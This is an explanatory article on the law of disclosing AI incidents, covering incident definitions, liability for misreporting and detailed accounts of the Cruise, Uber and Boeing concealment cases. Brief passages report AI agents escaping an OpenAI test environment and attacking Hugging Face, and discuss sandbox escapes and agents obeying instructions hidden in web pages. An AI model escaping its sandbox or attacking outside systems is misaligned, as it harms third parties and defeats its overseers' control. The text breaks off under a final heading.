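# Disclosure of AI Incidents to Regulators and Investors

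## What counts as an AI incident, and three ways to be liable for one

AI incident disclosure is the reporting of harmful or unauthorised behaviour by AI systems to regulators, emergency agencies, investors or the general public. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had systems for reporting incidents, but AI mostly has not. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counted only two jurisdictions with compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. China had required companies to report "illegal content" since 2023, and the European Union had adopted a duty to report "serious incidents". California joined them that September with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53. Much of the other relevant US law predates modern AI and deals with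 securities, data breaches, consumer protection or lying to the government.

A company whose AI system fails may therefore be liable for the failure, for keeping quiet about it, or for giving a false account of it.

### Incidents, near-misses and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. A clear example occurred in October 2023, when a driverless taxi owned by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped with her underneath it, and then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

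A near-miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a driverless car's software classifies a child as a shadow until the last second, but the car brakes in time. Nobody is hurt, but the same fault would have hurt somebody on a wetter road.

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the limits set by its developer or operator without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI.

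Official definitions of an AI incident tend to require either harm or a breach of the operator's controls. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A company's financial losses count as harm. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near-miss, is an "AI hazard". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a voluntary guide from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI.) The guide defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's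 controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside.

An agent might escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers test a model, and explore the internet until an engineer shuts it down. If it damaged nothing, Perset and Aranda's scheme classes the event as a hazard at most. For the three US agencies, it may already be a full incident, and a near-miss would be something earlier, such as an engineer finding an open network connection before the agent does. People can therefore agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether there was an incident to report. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident in mid-2025.

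Attacks on AI systems, such as copying a model without permission, are cybersecurity offences rather than control incidents because the AI is the target, not the source. The distinction is less clear when an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's action as instructed, so they do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

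In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. The proportions may differ for AI, but if they are even roughly similar, a reporting law that covers only actual harm and excludes near-misses would leave out most of what there is to learn.

### Causing the harm, failing to report it, reporting it falsely

A person injured by an AI system would normally sue for negligence. The claimant has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and that this caused a real loss. The usual remedy is damages. Governments can also sue over the failure, on other grounds. The California Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, and is asking for civil penalties and a court order to remove the danger. Criminal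 liability for the act itself is mostly theoretical so far. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) suggest that the US Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer-crime statutes and argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly let the misconduct happen. Prosecutors would then have to prove the developer's state of mind as well.

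Failing to report is a different wrong, and in theory a simpler one. The plaintiff is usually a public authority, and the usual sanction is a civil penalty. The authority has to show that a rule required the company to report this kind of event, that the event met the reporting trigger (the legal definition that decides whether an event is reportable), and that the company missed the deadline. It does not have to show that the failure to report harmed anyone. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

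This simplicity depends on which event triggers the duty to report, though. One of the four kinds of event that SB 53 makes reportable is loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". A state that accuses a developer of hiding such an event must first prove the injury and its cause, which is also one of the hardest parts of a negligence case.

Investors can rarely sue over silence alone. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a company's omission of information that a securities rule required, unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Powell (2024) notes in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can still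 punish the omission as a breach of its own rules.

The third wrong, false reporting, generally requires proof that a statement was untrue or misleading and that the matter was material, meaning important enough to count. Criminal and securities-fraud cases also require a guilty state of mind (scienter, in securities law). Who brings the case depends on who heard the statement. Federal prosecutors act when a company lies to a federal agency, the SEC or shareholders sue when it misleads the market, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general acts when it deceives consumers. Sanctions range from damages and civil penalties to criminal fines and, for individuals, prison.

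These offences are separate from whatever the government was investigating. Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman, went to federal prison for lying to investigators but was never convicted of insider trading, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018), a court may also increase a defendant's sentence for the underlying crime because of a false statement during the investigation.

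An omission can count as either silence or a falsehood. Cruise reported its 2023 crash to the federal road-safety regulator on a form that required a description of events before, during and after the impact, but it left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, treated this as a false record in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. If no rule had required a report and Cruise had sent nothing, there would have been no record to falsify. The word "misreporting" covers both giving a false, incomplete or late account and staying silent when there is a duty to report.

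### Who receives a report, and what they do with it

In the strict sense, incident reporting means formally notifying a designated government body. NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish it from information sharing, which is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

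A safety regulator, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars, reads reports for signs of a defect and can open an investigation or press for a recall. An emergency agency reads them to find out whether the public is in danger now and who else in government needs to know. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews them and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must also produce an anonymized yearly summary. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a developer can report fully to the state without its customers or shareholders finding out.

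Companies seldom address reports to prosecutors, who get them later as evidence and compare them with what the company knew when it wrote them. Investors use securities filings to decide whether to buy, sell or sue, and a public company must describe any material cybersecurity incident it suffers in such a filing. The public depends on whatever the company chooses to publish, except in special cases such as personal data. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. People who get such a notice can at least change a password or leave the service.

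These audiences have conflicting needs. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems meant both to teach safety lessons and to punish offenders are rare, because the prospect of a fine discourages frank reports. US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. A prosecutor would instead want a named, signed and dated account.

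### When it happens, when the company knows, when it tells

Three dates matter in law for every incident: when it happens, when the company detects it, and when the company tells someone. In the Cruise crash, all three fell within about a day. The crash happened on 2 October 2023, and by the next morning employees were trying to show NHTSA a video that included the dragging. At OpenAI, the first two dates were further apart. According to the California Attorney General, the company says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

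How soon a company reports an incident depends on how well it monitors its systems and, once it detects the incident, on its willingness to disclose it. Reporting laws mostly govern the delay after detection, because the deadline tends to run from when the company knows about the incident. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The SEC's reporting period for cybersecurity incidents starts later still, giving a company four business days from its own decision that the incident is material.

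A developer with poor monitoring detects fewer incidents, so its reporting period starts late or never, and it can miss an incident for weeks without breaking a deadline. Its poor monitoring might be negligent, but that is a claim about the underlying failure and has to be proved as one. The start of the period is also open to argument, because SB 53 does not define "discovering". An automated alert may fire on Monday, an engineer may read it on Wednesday, and a manager may understand it the following week.

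Liability for a false report depends on what the company knew when it made the report, so the third date is the one that matters. First reports are often wrong for innocent reasons. SB 53 allows a developer that learns more to file an amended report but does not require it.

### The claim

The claim to test is that misreporting creates more legal accountability than the underlying failure does. "More" could mean that a case is more likely, that it ends sooner, that the penalty is larger, or that the company afterwards changes how it builds and tests its systems. One of these can happen without the others. A quick and certain fine may be far smaller than the damages in a slow injury suit, and a company can correct its disclosures without changing its engineering.

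The claim is plausible mainly because a false record is easier to prove than negligent engineering. Cruise's crash began when a human driver's car threw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, so resolving a claim over her injuries means working out which vehicle caused which harm, and then whether a reasonable company's software would have detected a person underneath the car. The false-record charge required much less engineering analysis. The form called for an account of what happened after the crash, and the company had the video, but its narrative omitted the dragging. The difference may be greater for AI agents, because there is little agreement yet on what counts as reasonable care. NIST, NSA and CISA published their guide to handling control incidents three months after the attack on Hugging Face. It draws on older cybersecurity practice, which a court could consider, but compliance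 is voluntary.

The advantage is limited because the charge against Cruise required proof of intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, while negligence requires no proof of what anyone knew or meant. If the company's own files do not show knowledge, the false-record case may be harder to win than a negligence case.

The main reason to doubt the claim is that silence is often lawful when there is no duty to speak. Merken and Scarcella report that no US law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may not have to disclose it publicly if there was no data breach, no effect on investors or consumers, and no trigger specific to its industry. If that company says nothing, the law of misreporting does not apply, and it runs less risk than one that publishes a careless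 account.

There is some evidence from data breaches that companies do not report incidents that fall outside such duties. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), which found that under these exemptions companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

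## The Cruise robotaxi case

Cruise was a San Francisco company, about 79 per cent owned by General Motors (GM), that ran driverless taxis. Its crash of October 2023 is unusually well documented because the company published its own lawyers' investigation. In January 2024 Cruise (2024) filed a 105-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. But they worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators, so their account of each meeting with regulators rests mostly on what Cruise's staff remembered or wrote down. An engineering firm, Exponent, analysed the crash in an appendix.

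### The crash

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman crossing a street against the signal paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking and threw her into the next lane, and its driver fled. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did and ran over her. Exponent concluded that this second collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

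The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a manoeuvre to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. After a pause of less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others' and the software treated this as a malfunction. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

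Cruise therefore had a good defence for hitting the woman but a poor one for dragging her, and its reports left out the dragging.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

A contractor who reached the scene that night saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the stopped car and took more than 100 photographs and videos. At 3.45 a.m., in a chat channel with 77 employees, an engineering director posted data suggesting that the car had moved with the woman underneath. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2.14 a.m., but no one received a notification until 6.28. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting, and senior leaders discussed it at 6.45. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been in a position to know about the dragging by the time the first official briefing began.

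Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories and a fire department statement blamed the robotaxi and omitted the Nissan. Cruise had footage that proved the stories wrong, and it showed reporters a version that ended around the moment the robotaxi hit the woman. Its staff also told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. They believed this at midnight, but after the morning meetings the communications team knew it was false and kept saying it into the afternoon. One participant told the lawyers that senior leaders had considered correcting the company's public statement and decided that editing it would damage their credibility.

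Engineers also asked that day whether to take the cars off the road until they could fix the software. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt called the accident an "edge case". Cars with the same flaw kept driving for another three weeks, and for at least part of that time the state agency that could have stopped them did not know about the flaw.

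### What Cruise told each agency

On 3 October, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, along with NHTSA, the utilities commission and city officials. In most of these briefings, Cruise planned to play the 45-second video, say nothing specific about the dragging, and wait for questions. Staff called this letting the video "speak for itself".

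| Time on 3 October | Audience | What Cruise conveyed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 10.30 a.m. | NHTSA, by video call | Nothing in words. The video cut out before the dragging. |
| 11.30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Nothing in words. Most Cruise attendees recall playing the full video, with glitches. The DMV says the footage ended at the car's first stop. |
| About 12.30 p.m. | Utilities commission, by telephone | Nothing. |
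| 1.40 p.m. | NHTSA, by upload | The full video, which shows it. |
| 2.37 p.m. | NHTSA, first written report | Nothing. |
| 3.30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, which played properly. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. |

The afternoon meeting suggests that people who could see the video didn't need it explained. Two Cruise employees watching it for the first time both noticed at once that the car had started moving again.

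Cruise's failure to disclose is harder to blame on a bad internet connection in the NHTSA meeting. Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to notes from a preparatory meeting, and the team had an answer ready in case anyone asked about it. When the video failed, nobody asked, and nobody from Cruise brought it up. The attendees discussed how rescuers had told the car to stay put, and someone remarked that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible move, but Cruise did not mention that its car had done this. Attendees disagree about whether Cruise's engineer or a NHTSA official made the remark first.

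The DMV briefing is the most disputed. Cruise's chief legal officer was in the room with the DMV's director and says he did not yet know about the dragging. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish which video he had played. Quinn Emanuel thought it was probably the full one, but that this did not matter because nobody had described the dragging to the DMV. Some employees told the lawyers, mostly secondhand, that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice it. On 10 October the DMV asked for a longer video. Three days later Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation that left out the clearest camera angles of the impact and the pullover, and uploaded the original only after officials insisted.

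The utilities commission's complaint covers both the call and what Cruise later said about it. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), an analyst swore that Cruise's representative neither showed nor offered her any video. The representative told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to show it and she had declined, and internal messages partly support him. The commission requested the footage on 5 October, and Cruise supplied it on the 19th, the last day allowed. In its written answers, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of the lane but did not say that it had dragged anyone. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with the commission.

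### The written reports

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. The paralegal who wrote these reports at Cruise told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first one. He sent the draft to the deputy general counsel, who had called the car's movement the biggest issue that morning, and to a lawyer who had watched the video fail in the NHTSA meeting. The revisions included changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but no one discussed adding the dragging.

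Some employees later argued that the form covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected this argument because the instructions also cover "post-crash details".

The second report was wrong because of a simple misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates to the incident and, in particular, any news of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of the pedestrian. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates, although *Forbes* had reported the dragging several days earlier, quoting a local politician. Under Cruise's procedures, a report with no changes did not need a lawyer's approval, and there is no evidence that a lawyer read this one.

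Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. GM had pressed Cruise to include it, though one of Cruise's lawyers thought this unnecessary because a separate recall notice would cover the same facts.

### Carelessness or intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument for that finding is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the report that omitted the dragging, which would be an odd thing to do if it meant to hide the dragging from the agency.

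Ten months later Cruise admitted to the false-record charge, including the intent the charge requires. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and neither was tested at trial. Quinn Emanuel's clients had an interest in the milder finding, while Cruise made its admission as part of a deal that kept it out of court. The documents fit an account between the two, in which nobody seems to have planned a cover-up from the start, but people who knew about the dragging repeatedly saw that a regulator might not know and did nothing to correct that.

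In a commentary on the report, Luu argues that the behaviour the report condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most major technology companies. If so, other technology companies are likely to make similar mistakes when they first have to report to a safety regulator.

### The suspension and the recall

On 16 October officials from the DMV and the highway patrol told Cruise that they felt misled. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, under two rules. The first requires immediate suspension where public safety demands it, and the DMV cited the car's behaviour after the collision. The second covers any act or omission by a company that makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. For this, the DMV cited Cruise's failure on 3 October to disclose the pullover, which it said had made it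 harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Because of the suspension, Cruise also lost its authority from the utilities commission to carry passengers in driverless cars.

The first ground could have supported a suspension even if Cruise had been completely frank, but the timing suggests that the concealment mattered. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but acted only after the angry meeting on the 16th. The day before the suspension, a political consultant, citing an official in the governor's office, told Cruise that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the whole video. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain why the car had moved and why the company had not shared complete data. There is no way to know whether a candid briefing would have shortened or prevented the suspension.

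The recall is easier to attribute to the software flaw, which Cruise would have had to fix however honest it had been. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October, covering this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. On 2 November Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles under the federal rules on safety defects, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision. Cruise's decision in late October to halt driverless service in every city is harder to attribute to the flaw alone, because the company told NHTSA that it wanted to rebuild public trust.

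### Three penalties for misreporting

The California Public Utilities Commission was the first to settle. One of its rules forbids companies from misleading it, and a company can break this rule by omitting essential facts, even if it did not intend to deceive. Cruise offered $75,000. A commission judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full account. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and in June 2024 the commission accepted a settlement that also required Cruise to send it reports of collisions in California.

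The $112,500 penalty, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum, was the maximum only under the law on charter carriers' permits. The commission had also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, counting each day as a separate offence. Over 15 days that comes to $1.5 million, the figure that *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation* (Liedtke, 2024) gave as Cruise's possible fine. The commission turned down calls for an independent investigation, according to *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (SFist, 2024).

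In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA asserted in its *Consent Order* that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both of the incomplete reports. Federal law makes it a civil violation to disobey one of the agency's reporting orders, and each day counts as a separate violation. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

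Besides imposing a penalty, the order required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days for at least two years on its software updates, its cars' traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to decide whether its service was safe enough to expand. Cruise also had to meet the agency every quarter, with GM present. A reporting offence thus gave the regulator a regular view of the company's engineering, although the order did not require any particular change to the cars.

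In November 2024 federal prosecutors filed the false-record charge and deferred prosecution for three years. Besides paying the $500,000 fine, Cruise agreed to run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. If Cruise broke the agreement, prosecutors could prosecute the charge.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave several reasons for deferring prosecution. Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and published the findings. It had also handed over some legally privileged documents, made witnesses available and shared information that the government could not otherwise have obtained. The employees Cruise held responsible had left. Cruise offered this cooperation after learning that the government had opened an investigation. The deal also meant that prosecutors no longer had to prove intent to a jury, an advantage they did not list. Cruise's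 own published investigation had found that the evidence did not establish intent.

### What the crash and the concealment cost

The three penalties for misreporting add up to $2,112,500. Claims Journal reported that GM's settlement with the injured woman was worth at least $8 million. That settlement resulted mainly from the crash, although publicity about a cover-up may have increased the amount. Neither Cruise nor GM has disclosed the cost of the recall. The software update probably cost much less than keeping the fleet idle, which was also a result of the suspension.

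The penalties were tiny compared with the $1 billion of revenue that, according to Liedtke, GM had forecast Cruise would bring in by 2025. At that rate, Cruise's revenue would have covered all three fines in less than a day.

The injury cost Cruise more money than the misreporting, but the misreporting led to more government cases than the injury did. All three had been settled by November 2024, 13 months after the crash, while NHTSA's investigation into whether the cars were safe around pedestrians was still open. The injured woman had settled her claim by June 2024.

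The executives left mostly because of the concealment. Vogt resigned, and Cruise fired nine executives, including the chief operating officer and the chief legal and policy officer. No regulator ordered these departures, but Quinn Emanuel had faulted the leadership for how it dealt with regulators, and prosecutors counted the removals in Cruise's favour. Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its workforce. Those layoffs resulted more from the loss of its business, which both the crash and the concealment had caused.

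In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars before the crash, so GM might have closed the service anyway. But because of the suspension, Cruise had also lost its main market and more than a year of driverless operation while its rival Waymo kept expanding. GM's announcement came less than three months after the consent order, which had placed Cruise under two years of close supervision by NHTSA.

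## Criminal liability for false reports

Prosecutors charged Cruise with one of five federal offences they can use when a company lies about or hides an incident. Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind, and all five apply to individuals as well as companies.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Making a materially false statement, using a false document, or concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", in a federal matter | Knowing and wilful | 5 years |
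| Falsified records (1519) | Falsifying, hiding or destroying a record, or making a false entry in one | Knowing, and with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the administration of a federal matter | 20 years |
| Obstruction of an agency proceeding (1505) | Trying to influence, obstruct or impede a proceeding pending before a federal agency | Awareness of the proceeding, and an improper purpose | 5 years |
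| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (371) | Agreeing with at least one other person to obstruct a government function by deceit, where one of them then acts on the agreement | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Misprision of a felony (4) | Actively concealing another person's federal felony and not promptly reporting it | Full knowledge of the felony | 3 years |

A company cannot go to prison, so the fine is the more important penalty. The usual maximum for a felony is $500,000, the amount Cruise agreed to pay. A court can impose a larger fine, up to twice the company's gain or the victims' loss from the offence.

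### What the offences cover

The broadest statute on false reports, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, applies to "any matter within the jurisdiction" of the federal government, with no exception for unsolicited statements. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 covered both statements, which he had volunteered, because the agencies had the authority to investigate such claims. An AI developer that voluntarily reports a model escape to a federal agency likewise risks prosecution if it lies, even if it had no legal duty to report.

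Prosecutors use the section regularly. TRAC, which compiles federal court data, counted 190 convictions under it in what appears to be the first half of fiscal year 2026.

Section 1519 carries the longest sentence. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. It applies even if no investigation has begun, as long as the person had one in mind. Its text does not require the false detail to be material. The Supreme Court has limited where prosecutors can bring such a case. Law360's *Justices Reject Feds' Venue Theory In Twitter Spying Case* reported in June 2026 that a former Twitter employee who sent false documents to federal agents had to face trial in Washington state, where he sent them, not in California, where the agents worked.

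Section 371 suits a deception involving several people and many small steps, because prosecutors can charge the whole scheme without relying on one false statement. Misprision is narrower and could cover a company that hid a theft by outside hackers, but probably not one that hid a break-in by its own AI agent. Software cannot commit a felony, so prosecutors would have to find a person who had committed one.

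### Why a lie is easier to prove than unsafe engineering

Federal law has no general crime of building an unsafe product. Some industries have criminal safety rules, and a state can charge manslaughter if someone dies. In a manslaughter case, though, the prosecutor has to show what the engineers should have done differently and that their failure to do it caused the death.

A false-report case avoids most of these difficulties, as the Cruise charge did. If an AI company writes a letter telling a federal agency that its model never left the sandbox, but the company's logs show the model connecting to outside servers, the prosecutor needs the letter, the logs, and evidence that someone who wrote or approved the letter knew what the logs showed. Under section 1001, a false statement is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision, even if the agency never believed it.

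A US company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so one employee with the necessary intent can be enough to convict the company.

### Where the offences stop

Silence is usually lawful unless a statute, regulation or official form requires disclosure. David Safavian, a federal official, asked his agency's ethics office whether he could accept a trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, but left out relevant facts about Abramoff's business with the agency. A jury convicted him of concealment under section 1001, among other charges. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions because no law had required him to tell the ethics office everything, even after he chose to consult it. Similarly, an AI company that leaves relevant facts out of a voluntary briefing may commit no crime if everything it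 says is true. In Britain, withholding certain safety information about self-driving vehicles can itself be an offence.

A misleading answer can also escape conviction if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had too. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was true and the lawyer could have asked again. Many lower courts apply the same reasoning to false statements under section 1001. By that standard, Cruise could have written that its car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, since it did stop briefly before dragging her. The defence is much weaker when a form asks for a complete account, as NHTSA's did.

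An honest mistake is not a crime under any of the five sections. The Cruise paralegal who misunderstood a colleague's message and told NHTSA that there were no updates would have had a good defence to a charge over that report. Section 1001 also does not punish trivial errors. Giving the wrong version number for a model would rarely affect what an agency did, though it could if the agency were trying to find every copy of a faulty version.

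The offences also mostly protect the federal government. A false report to a state agency, such as the one that receives reports under California's SB 53, would ordinarily fall under state law, and a lie told only to customers usually falls under consumer-protection law.

### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, became security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The FTC was already investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker found a log-in key in publicly posted code and used it to download Uber drivers' data. Sullivan gave the FTC a presentation and sworn testimony about Uber's security, including its encryption.

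The appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), describes what happened next. In October 2016 hackers got in by nearly the same method and took the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and his staff tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research and did not mention that they had taken any data.

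Sullivan falsely told some colleagues that Uber's general counsel knew about this. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

In October 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision. He faced up to eight years in prison, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025), but warned that future offenders should expect to go to prison.

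Among other grounds for appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court replied that authorisation depends on whether the hackers had permission when they gained access, and noted that Sullivan had considered the hack unauthorised when it happened. It added that if companies could grant permission retroactively, hackers could steal data and then demand immunity along with the ransom.

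Sullivan also wanted the jury to be told that it had to find a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC proceeding. The court held that the ordinary elements of section 1505 already imply one, at least where there was only one proceeding and the defendant knew about it. Sullivan argued that two other federal appeals courts require this instruction, and he took the point to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that it declined to hear the case, so his conviction stands.

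Sullivan's other objection, which matters more for AI companies, was that the jury should have had to decide whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. McKeown did not need to decide this, because Uber accepted that it had a duty to disclose, and under a separate statute a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence is as guilty as the person who commits it. The court was sure that any jury convicting Sullivan for withholding the information must also have found that he caused Uber to withhold it. It therefore remains unclear in that court, which covers California, whether an executive obstructs an investigation by keeping quiet when neither the executive nor the company has a duty to speak. An AI developer under investigation might well deny that it has such a duty.

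### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed but later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off.

The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about that change. An FAA group decided how much training pilots needed for the new plane. According to the Justice Department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), two of Boeing's technical pilots learned about the change in November 2016 and concealed it from the group. The FAA's training report and airlines' manuals then omitted MCAS. In a January 2017 email quoted in the Justice Department's charging document,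 a Boeing employee told the FAA to "Delete MCAS" from the report because it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope".

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing under section 371 and deferred the prosecution the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility for the deception. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski) reported a fine of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The fine was just under a tenth of the total and equalled what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots.

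Prosecutors could prove this case without showing that MCAS was unsafe, but this meant the charge did not cover some of the worst engineering. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, and those readings were false in both crashes. Better training might have helped the pilots respond, but the sensor would still have failed.

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only person prosecutors charged. In messages to a colleague in November 2016, he described MCAS behaving strangely in a simulator and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" implies that he had not known his earlier statements were false, but prosecutors argued that he knew from then on and kept the information from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed, and that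 the company and the government had made him a scapegoat.

A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 for wire fraud and for fraud involving aircraft parts. The judge dismissed the parts charges before trial, and in March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, so prosecutors had to connect Forkner's dealings with the FAA to the airlines' purchases of planes. None of the offences in the table requires such a connection. The acquittal therefore does not prove that a false-statement charge would have failed, though that charge would also have required the jury to find that he lied on purpose.

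### How Boeing's agreement ended

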